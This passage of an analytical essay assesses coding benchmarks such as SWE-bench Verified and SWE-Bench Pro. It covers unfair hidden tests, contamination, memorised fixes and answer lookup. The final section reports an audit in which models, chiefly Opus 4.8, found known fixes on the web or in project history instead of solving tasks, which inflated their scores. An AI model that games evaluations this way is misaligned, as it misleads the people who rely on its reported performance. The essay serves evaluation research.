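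The 45.5% therefore isn't a pass rate, and it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's patches. Different tasks, large changes, and prompts that deliberately leave things out all contribute to the gap between 99% and 45.5%. Someone who solves every fully specified task and then misses an unstated requirement may have reasoned well about the question they were asked.

Cognition also has a commercial interest, since it sells the coding agent Devin. It presents FrontierCode as support for its view that software engineering by AI agents is "far from solved", which implies there is still a market for a product built around the models. Outside maintainers were involved, which makes the criteria more credible, but Cognition still chose what to measure and how to weight it.

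### What can be said for pass rates

Defenders of pass rates can point out that maintainers in METR's study approved 68% of the changes that their own projects had already accepted, although they rated most of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. A test suite may be wrong, but it normally produces the same result when rerun on the same code.

Tests are also much cheaper than expert review. In the 2025 trial of *LiveCodeBench Pro*, running o4-mini-high cost about ten cents per problem. Expert review takes so long that METR covered only 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. A laboratory that wants to compare 20 versions of a model in a week can't send every patch to a maintainer.

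The more basic reply is that solving a hard, unfamiliar problem requires some form of reasoning, whether or not the model's method resembles a person's. A model can sometimes guess correctly, especially with ten attempts, but luck can't plausibly explain full marks at a live final.

How well this reply works depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means finding correct solutions to unfamiliar problems, a pass rate on new problems with good tests measures it fairly directly. If it also includes noticing errors, rejecting impossible requests or knowing why a method works, a model can have a high pass rate and still reason poorly, as Opus 4.8's results on the flawed engineering problems suggest.

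The critics' own evidence also consists largely of pass rates. The medallists compared types of problem by which programs passed, and REFUTE counts the inputs that break a program when it is run. Their results are a reason to test more kinds of task and report the scores separately, but a machine can still grade them. Machine grading is not enough to judge whether code is pleasant to maintain, because the maintainers' opinion is part of what the evaluator is trying to measure.

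## Whether hidden tests in repository benchmarks judge fairly

Tests should at least show whether a patch works, even if they can't replace a maintainer's opinion. In repository benchmarks they often don't show this, because the tests come from one developer's fix, while the issue usually describes a symptom without saying how to fix it.

### Tests written for one fix

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, so their test requires a two-sentence warning in the exact words they agreed on while discussing the change. A model sees only the issue, not that discussion. A patch that made the setting work would fail, and so would one that gave the same warning in other words.

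A test that requires behaviour the issue never mentions does no harm in the original project, because only one fix has to pass it. It becomes unfair when a benchmark applies it to other fixes. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) proposes asking whether every correct fix would pass if the fixes were written by competent developers who had read the issue but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. In one task from the web framework Django, a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return the string "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. A developer could reasonably return the values the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

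### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

In 2024, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove tasks like these. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major fault.

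Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had unclear descriptions and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. In total, 68.3% failed the screening for these or other reasons, which left about 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many of the hardest tasks as possible and chose the rest at random to form the 500-task SWE-bench Verified. Because a single reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task, the 61.1% figure probably overstates how many tasks had unfair tests.

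GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on the new set. The remaining tasks were easier on average, but that doesn't explain the whole increase, because scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. OpenAI would expect scores to rise within a difficulty level if the screening had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

Some faulty tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 of the 40 invalid and estimated that between 5% and 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

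### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark, so it selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

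OpenAI judged 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%, to be flawed. In 49 of them (35.5% of the 138), the tests were too strict about how a model wrote its fix. In another 26 (18.8%), they checked features that the issue didn't mention. The other seven (5.1%) had various faults.

The tests for one pylint task are too strict because they require a function called `get_annotation`. Pylint comes with a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user wanted the diagrams to include the types that programmers write next to variable names, so that a text variable `a` would appear as `a : String`. A developer could do this by adding a few lines to an existing function, but that patch would fail the tests because it lacks `get_annotation`.

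The sympy-18199 task shows the other common fault. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For instance, if *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, then 0 should be among the answers, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17.

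The developer who added the missing zero fixed two other reported problems in the same change, which also extended the function to values of *p* that aren't prime. The task description includes only the report about the zero, but the tests cover all three. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

### What the 82 tasks show

If OpenAI's engineers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed. The true share could be higher because they did not review 362 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% of reviewed tasks to tests that reject correct solutions, but its breakdown puts only 75 tasks in the two main categories, so the share that definitely rejects correct solutions is slightly lower, at 15% of the benchmark.

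Even 15% is well above Brand and Denain's estimate. Most of the difference seems to come from how readily the reviewers called a task faulty. Brand and Denain rejected 35% of the tasks they examined. That rate would give about 48 faulty tasks among OpenAI's 138, or just under 10% of the benchmark. Their rate comes from only 40 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 50%.

OpenAI's engineers may also have had more information than the 2024 reviewers. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview published with the audit, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins said she believed the engineers could see the models' solutions. She explained that a fault is much easier to spot when a reviewer can look at a capable model's attempt than when they have to imagine what might go wrong. This would help explain why the 2024 reviewers, three to a task, had passed all 82.

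A model can still pass some flawed tasks. In April 2026, Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, wrote on Hacker News that an Anthropic model had reached 93.9%. A model with that score fails about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

In reply to OpenAI's criticism, Press said that the benchmark was now saturated at 93.9%, but that anyone below that score still had room to improve. Other users objected that he had not addressed the charge that the tests reject valid solutions. SWE-bench's creators accept that some tasks can't be solved, and Latent Space reports that they put its ceiling at 87% to 95%, which would mean 25 to 65 unsolvable tasks. But a model that climbs from 84% to 94% has to pass many tests that OpenAI considers unfair, and it is unclear what that part of the gain measures.

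### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were larger, models scored lower on them, and OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorised fixes.

The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models explain only part of this rise. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when Deng, Da and colleagues launched the benchmark, but Scale AI's leaderboard has since listed the same model at 41.8%, using its high reasoning setting with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. The leaderboard's best score is 61.5%, so the 80.3% probably came from a developer's own harness.

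OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter checked the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of these several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a question that the description leaves open. A researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

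In July 2026, OpenAI concluded from these results that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. It had found overly strict tests, unstated requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that covered too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary, a library catalogue. The description asks for one space, but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

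Tests that cover too little can accept incorrect patches. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a task that asks for a new cache, which stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again. The tests check only how the code handles errors, so a patch can pass even if its cache never stores anything.

### How a model can pass broken tasks

At first sight, a score of 80.3% seems impossible if 30% of the tasks are broken. But a model's score has two parts:

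score = (1 − b)·s + b·t

Here *b* is the share of tasks that are broken, *s* is the share of sound tasks the model solves, and *t* is the share of broken tasks it passes. With *b* = 0.30, a model that solves every sound task gets 70 percentage points from them. To reach 80.3%, it must also pass 34% of the broken ones. If it solves only 95% of the sound tasks, it must pass 46% of the broken ones.

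Weak tests account for some of these passes. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are not broken, and in about 69 of the broken ones the fault they named most often was weak tests. A model that passed all 551 of these tasks would score 75.4%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass at least 36 of the other 180 broken tasks, where the fault was usually a strict test, an unstated requirement or a misleading description.

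A strict test rejects a correct patch only if the patch differs from the original fix in the detail the test checks. If a new function has an obvious name, most programmers will choose that name and pass. A model may also match the detail because it memorized the original fix or found it online. In the Latent Space interview, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that SWE-bench Verified had begun to measure how well a model guesses a function's name.

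### Independent audits

Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, checked both benchmarks for tests that are too strict. They gave each task's description and tests to two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and each model rated the task from 1 to 4. A rating of 3 or higher means that the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged the tasks that both models rated that high. To measure the method's accuracy, they set aside 206 tasks whose tests were already classed, based on earlier evidence, as either too strict or fine. The method flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the others, although most of the 206 were clear cases.

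Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. Correcting the first figure for the method's error rates, as was done for the contest suites, leaves it at about 23%. The 35% figure is less certain because they had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be fine, so they could not measure false alarms there.

They defined strict tests broadly, telling the models to flag a task even if most developers would make the choice that the test requires. Only 39 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (8%) got the top rating, for tests that check how a developer wrote the fix instead of whether the problem is gone. That share is within Brand and Denain's range. Estimates of the share of unfair tasks therefore depend heavily on whether "unfair" means that a test could reject a correct fix or that it probably would.

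Aggarwal and Hu also tested their ratings by running code. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed flagged tasks without breaking any existing behaviour, all from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified. A language model then loosened the tests, removing only requirements that the issue did not specify. The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the original fix, and patches that had passed before still had to pass. The loosened tests accepted 61% of the collected patches.

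In one of these tasks, a user's issue asks for pylint to stop storing data in one folder and to follow a standard that places it under `~/.local/share`. The original test requires a different folder, meant for temporary data. All 30 submissions failed this test but passed once it accepted other locations. However, the loosened test would also accept a folder that nothing in the issue supports using.

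Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% that passed on flagged tasks will be wrong in the same way. The 32-point difference between flagged and unflagged tasks is therefore better evidence of unfair tests than the 61% alone, although the sample is compatible with a difference of 14 to 50 points.

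If every patch that passed the loosened tests were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. Scores may also be too high because some tests are too lenient. Aggarwal and Hu cite the SWE-ABS project, whose stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. At that rate, a submission with 375 passes would lose about 75 tasks.

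Datacurve measured how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misgrade patches. According to VentureBeat, the company drew 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations three times on each. A language model then judged whether each patch solved its task. By that model's judgement, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. The corresponding figures for DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, were 0.3% and 1.1%.

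Datacurve has a commercial reason to prefer its own benchmark, and 30 tasks is a small sample. But *SWEPatchTest* (2026) found a similar contrast when selecting reliable tests for its own work. It used a language model to score each task's tests from 0 to 100, and required at least 80. Only 461 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks met that standard, compared with 110 of DeepSWE's 113. The standard also covers how strong the tests are, so the 270 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that missed it aren't necessarily broken.

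### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI responded by repairing the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* cites OpenAI's estimate without disputing it and reports changing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. The table counts each task once, under its main fault.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 | Correct patches fail |
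| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests cover too little | 1 | 33 | Incomplete patches pass |
| Description gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct patches fail |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The first three rows most closely match OpenAI's categories. Together they cover 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's 27% to 34%. The largest group is grading faults that have little to do with what a test demands. In 16 of the removed tasks, for example, the grader required a whole test file to pass, so one unreliable test could cause a correct patch to be rejected.

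Scale AI's engineers required each repaired description to state every behaviour that the hidden tests checked, without explaining how the original developer had achieved it. They did not loosen any test to match a description, and they removed most tasks with faulty tests. When they rewrote a description in response to a reported fault, another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its reference fix, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team accepted the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

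One task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test expects "Sample", but the original task description led models to report "Sample.app". No model passed until the engineers added to the description that the program should remove the ".app" ending. All five systems then passed the unchanged test.

The team compared results before and after 27 such repairs. Every system had failed 18 of these tasks in the original version, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. This is the most direct evidence that missing information, rather than a lack of ability, caused many of the failures. The repairs also make the tasks somewhat easier because models no longer have to infer the missing details, so the leading models' scores of about 99% on the repaired benchmark don't show how well they would handle a vague request.

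### OpenAI's interests and its choice of tasks

OpenAI has a stake in these audits because the benchmarks rank its own models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in one company's index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from discrediting the benchmark, but it had recommended it in February even though Google's Gemini 3 was ahead of OpenAI's models there.

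OpenAI's motives matter less because the other audits found faults to a similar extent. Aggarwal and Hu are independent of OpenAI, and Scale AI had a strong reason to defend its own benchmark. Their findings support OpenAI's overall figure but not its verdict on any particular task. As Ganhotra complained, OpenAI did not say which tasks were broken, so outsiders can't compare its list with Scale AI's.

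A more serious weakness is that in February OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are likely to be concentrated. Aggarwal and Hu, who rated all 500 tasks, flagged 85% of those that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. OpenAI's minimum of 82 flawed tasks remains valid, but the 59.4% can't be applied to the rest of the benchmark. An audit of failures is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because solutions usually pass them.

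In July, the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged. They had to form their own opinion before reading the filter's analysis, but they could still have expected to find faults. "Not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of the 286 tasks, and OpenAI doesn't report mixing in unflagged tasks to see how often the engineers would call a sound one broken. Scale AI's engineers were harder to convince, and they and the final reviewers made no changes to 43 of the 200 tasks that Scale AI's own audits had flagged.

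If OpenAI's engineers were wrong about a similar share of their 249 tasks, about 195 would remain, or 27% of the benchmark. Some of the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag may also be broken, and neither the engineers nor the investigating agents reviewed them.

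## How much of a score comes from having seen the answer

A model may know the original fix from its training data (contamination) or find it during the evaluation (answer lookup). Evaluators can prevent lookup by blocking access to the sources, and they can usually tell from the record of a run whether it happened. They can't remove what a model learned in training, and they rarely know what the training data contained.

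It is much easier to show that a model had access to an answer than to show how that affected its score. The model may not have retained a fix that it was exposed to, or it may have retained one that it could have produced anyway.

### Scores that fall at the training cutoff

The earliest evidence came from comparing old problems with new ones. In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and submitted its programs to the contest's judge. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved 81% of the easy problems released by then and 12% of those released later. Its score fell from 44% to zero on medium problems and from 11% to zero on hard ones.

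Huang and colleagues compared problems with similar Codeforces difficulty ratings, in case the later problems were harder. Those ratings depend on how contestants did at the time, so if contestants improved over the decade, a problem rated 1000 in 2023 would be harder than one with the same rating in 2011. But that would produce a gradual decline, and GPT-4's scores dropped abruptly.

GPT-4-turbo, whose training data ran to April 2023, did slightly worse than GPT-4 on problems from before September 2021 but better on those released between the two models' cutoffs. Both did poorly on problems from after April 2023. If the problems had suddenly become harder in September 2021, both models' scores would have dropped at that point.

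Huang and colleagues also created a leak on purpose. They fine-tuned two open models on 7,000 contest problems published before 2017, with about ten solutions to each. The models improved markedly on easy Codeforces problems from those years but not on recent ones.

If the newer easy problems were as hard as the older ones, about 70 of GPT-4's 81 points on the older ones came from exposure. That is a very large effect, but it was measured in one model from 2023. The fall in LiveCodeBench scores is similar evidence, though models have since solved unseen problems at live contests. Comparing scores by date also can't show which problems a model remembers.

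Comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff requires problems from both periods, and SWE-bench Verified no longer has them. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *BenchChecker* that most of its fixes date from before 2023, while nearly all leading models have training data from 2024 or later. Researchers have therefore had to look for other signs of exposure in repository tasks.

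### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

One approach is to set a task that should be impossible without prior knowledge. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code or a list of files, and the repositories in SWE-bench Verified average 764 Python files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks.

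The task isn't quite impossible, because about 27% of the issues mention the file, and someone who knows Django well could often guess where it handles time zones. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the issues that contained file paths or import statements, and o3 still scored 70%. They also tried 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. The best score on these was 53% according to their summary, although their chart goes up to 56%.

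A better comparison uses newer issues from SWE-bench's own repositories, because a model that only knows Django's layout should do equally well on those. According to the chart, the ten models averaged 67% on SWE-bench Verified and 50% on both the newer issues and the outside projects. This suggests that they had learned something about the benchmark's tasks and not only about its repositories. The gap may be smaller than the chart shows, because the paper's text gives a higher range for the newer issues (50% to 68%, compared with 43% to 59% in the chart). Some of the newer issues may also concern files that didn't exist when the models' training ended.

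Liang and colleagues also compared SWE-bench Verified with 200 other SWE-bench tasks, on which the models averaged about 64%. They take the higher score on SWE-bench Verified as a sign that models have memorised the more popular set. But about two-thirds of the tasks outside SWE-bench Verified had failed OpenAI's screening, many for unclear descriptions. The clearer descriptions in SWE-bench Verified would make the right file easier to guess even for a model that had seen neither set.

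In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) in the answer also appeared in the fixed code. For Claude Opus 4, this overlap was 35% on SWE-bench Verified, 18% on newer issues from the same repositories and 14% on issues from other repositories.

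Most of the overlap between the models' output and the fixed function comes from text that was already in the faulty version, which has been public for longer. The two versions usually share most of their text. When Liang and colleagues compared the models' output with both, the Claude models' output on SWE-bench Verified was only a few percentage points closer to the fixed version. On newer issues, most models' output was closer to the faulty one.

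*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) repeats the file-naming test with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It compares SWE-bench Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from many projects, and with recent tasks from SWE-rebench. Claude 3.5 named every file in the fix for 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 12% of the BeetleBox issues.

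The sixfold advantage in the paper's summary exaggerates the difference, because it is based on naming every file that a fix changes, which is harder when there are several. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 73% of tasks, and when it named one it usually named them all. On BeetleBox, it named at least one for 43%. The ratio between these two rates, less than two to one, is a fairer measure.

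When Prathifkumar and colleagues included a list of files in the prompt, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 84% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 87% of the 109 SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025. Without the list, those figures fell to 73% and 35%. The newer SWE-rebench issues were evidently no harder to understand, but Claude often couldn't supply the file names itself. It could have learned SWE-bench's file names from the projects' public code without being trained on the fixes.

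In a normal evaluation, the model can search the repository, so remembering a file's name may only save it a few steps. Having seen the fix also doesn't always help the model find the faulty code. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 tasks that the ten best systems all failed, even though the fixes were probably in their training data. In 16 of these tasks, the systems looked for the fault in the wrong part of the code.

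### Models that recite the fix

Reproducing the fix itself is stronger evidence that a model has seen the answer. In their last test, Liang and colleagues gave models only the lines of code just before each change and asked them to continue. The share of tasks in which a model reproduced at least one changed piece exactly ranged from 12% (o3-mini) to 32% (Claude Opus 4). Some of these pieces may be short and easy to predict, so a model could match them without having seen the fix. The test covered only SWE-bench Verified, so there is no score on newer tasks to show how often that happens.

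In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. GPT-5 received a task's description, tests and reference fix, then had 15 turns to draw out this information from the other model. It could reword its prompts and write the opening of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

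All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identifier of a Django task about usernames, and its answer contained the corrected rule and the exact line numbers of the change. This is hard to explain unless the model had seen the fix, or at least the corrected file.

The published example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence that the model had seen the answer. Claude reproduced a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the fix was to delete those lines, and GPT-5's question had already mentioned stopping the behaviour they produced. Claude could have learned the lines from older copies of Astropy, and the code supplied during an evaluation would include them anyway.

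OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recite, but it says recall was much rarer on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model recited a complete fix.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often newer models recall benchmark tasks. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and judged whether its replies contained details it had not yet received. They found clear evidence of recall in more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks for every model. That figure includes tasks where the model only named a file or function, which is weaker evidence because Liang and colleagues' models could also name the right file for about half of the newer issues. Recall of part of the patch or the tests is stronger evidence, and every model showed it in more than 18% of tasks.

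Recall matters most when a task can hardly be solved without it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

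If memory explained all 31 successes, it would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. The actual effect could be smaller, because some of the successes may have been good guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks. The 31 tasks therefore show that recall can produce a pass, but they don't establish a minimum or maximum for the points it adds.

Comparing a model's patches with the reference fix doesn't establish whether the model had seen the answer. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring tasks (reorganising code without changing what it does), found that passing patches by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 looked little like the originals. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but Wu and colleagues point out that a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened three SWE-bench benchmarks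 for signs of memorisation when it released Opus 4.7, and left the suspicious tasks out of its headline scores.

### Estimating the points

Leaving out tasks the model may have seen also gives an estimate of how much exposure adds to its score. Wu and colleagues developed a way to find such tasks without access to the training data. They first test whether the model trained on a task's repository. They collect pieces of code that recur within the repository and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. They then show the model the beginning of each piece and count how often it supplies the word.

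Suppose a model that had never seen the repository would get 10% of these words right. It would get 12 or more out of 50 right only about 0.3% of the time, so a model that scores 12 has probably seen the repository. Every closed model tested passed this threshold for the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, as expected for such well-known projects.

They then check whether the fix was still in the repository's code at the model's training cutoff. They count the task as contaminated if it was, and as clean if developers had removed or replaced the fix by then. For most of the leading systems, this left 174 of the 500 tasks as clean.

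The ten best systems on the leaderboard in October 2025 scored between 4 and 8 points lower on the clean tasks than on the full benchmark. Much of this drop occurs because the clean set has a larger share of hard tasks. Tasks that would take an engineer over an hour make up 15% of it, compared with 9% of the full benchmark. Giving each level of difficulty the weight it has in the full benchmark reduces the drops to between 1 and 5 points, or about 3 on average.

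A drop of 3 points could also be luck, since a system that solves 70% of such tasks in the long run could easily score between 63% and 77% on 174 of them. Some of the tasks counted as clean may also not be, because a model could have seen the fix in the original pull request or in SWE-bench's own data file, even if the code later changed.

Wu and colleagues report that the drop shrank from 42.5% of the score for 2023 models to 5.2% for 2025 models, and conclude that newer models rely less on memory. That may be right, but early systems solved few tasks, so a few remembered fixes made up a large share of their scores. Their other main finding, that memory matters more on harder tasks, depends on just 25 clean tasks that would take one to four hours, so one more success would raise the score on those tasks by 4 percentage points.

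Chen, Yang and colleagues kept the tasks but disguised the repositories. Their software renames files, classes and functions throughout a project, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also rewords the issue, reorders functions, and rewrites the code near the fault without changing its behaviour. The tests still apply because the software translates the model's work back into the original names.

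Scores fell for all four models. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell the most, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the team tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue lowered scores by at most two points.

New names might make any repository harder to work with, so the team also disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This is the right kind of check, but a weak one. If the score had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 tasks instead of 19, and chance could hide a difference that small.

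The models mostly lost time finding their way around the renamed code. In one Django task, a model needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch. Since the harness stopped every run at 250 actions, some runs may have failed because they reached that limit. An engineer who had used Django for ten years would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it. The drop of 6 to 14 points therefore measures the effect of familiarity with the whole project, and having seen the particular fix is only part of that familiarity.

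To isolate the effect of having seen an answer, an experimenter has to control which models see it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses 2,048 small invented programming tasks, each with four possible values to insert into a program. Only one value works, and nothing in the task reveals which. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half of the tasks and another copy on the answers to the rest, then compared the two copies on every task so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

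Seeing the answers beforehand raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Without that exposure, the models were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks, and some remained when all the names in them were changed.

Each copy saw each of its answers 64 times in training and still got most of the tasks wrong. So even when we find a benchmark in the training data, we still know little about how much it helped. We can't use Singh's figures to correct scores on other benchmarks, because the models chose from four options instead of writing programs, and the effect depends on how heavily they trained on the answers.

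Later training also changes the effect. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes small models given five copies of a test set early in training. Their advantage on school mathematics problems faded as training continued, then reappeared after fine-tuning on similar tasks. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), also on mathematics, training on fresh data again reduced the advantage, but fine-tuning could lower scores by overwriting the memorised problems. So the number of copies in the training data alone can't predict how many points a model gained.

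Exposure can even raise scores on tasks a model has never seen. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) added near-duplicates of some items from a reasoning benchmark to models' training data, at about their natural rate. All three models also improved on the benchmark's other items. Midway through training, one model's lead was 15 points on the items with duplicates and 13 on the rest. If the same happens with code, Wu and colleagues' comparison of contaminated and clean tasks underestimates the inflation, because scores rise on both.

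### Looking up the fix during the evaluation

Answer lookup is easier to measure because an evaluator can inspect what the model did and then repeat the test with the sources blocked. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer, did both in 2026. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an auditing model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, one for each public task, without knowing which runs had passed.

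It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, the model had found the fix on the public web. In 9%, the model had found the fix in the project's history, which came with the task and included later changes. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from their own copies of the tasks, but Cursor used older copies.

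With both sources closed, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The 14-point drop is a better measure of the inflation than the 63%. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks with open access, and by the auditor's count it had looked up the fix for about 400 of them. If it had failed all 400 without help, its score would have dropped to 32%. Its score dropped only to 73%, so it could evidently solve about three-quarters of those 400 without looking up the fix. It may still have recalled some of those fixes from training.

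Lookup also helps explain how a model can score high on a benchmark with many faulty tasks. If OpenAI is right that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken, a model that passes every sound task must also pass about 57% of the broken ones to reach 87.1%, compared with 10% to reach 73.0%.

Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages. The table shows six of the 18 results, with their overall ranks. Several models appear more than once in the full list because Cursor ran them at different effort settings.

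| Model and effort setting | Open access | Place | Sources closed | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 3 | 80.5% | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 9 | 71.6% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 10 | 75.2% | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 11 | 74.4% | 13 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 15 | 76.1% | 8 |

Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by almost three points with open access, but trailed it by more than four and fell to last place with the sources closed. The top model stayed first, but its lead over Opus 4.7 (max) shrank from more than six points to less than two.

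Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, and it prefers its own private benchmark to public ones. But it reported the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro for its own model, Composer, and Jain says that Cursor doesn't regard Composer's open-access score there as reliable. A greater weakness is that Jain gives no error rate for the auditing model, so the 63% is less certain than the scores. The scores also depend on the instructions, since models tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

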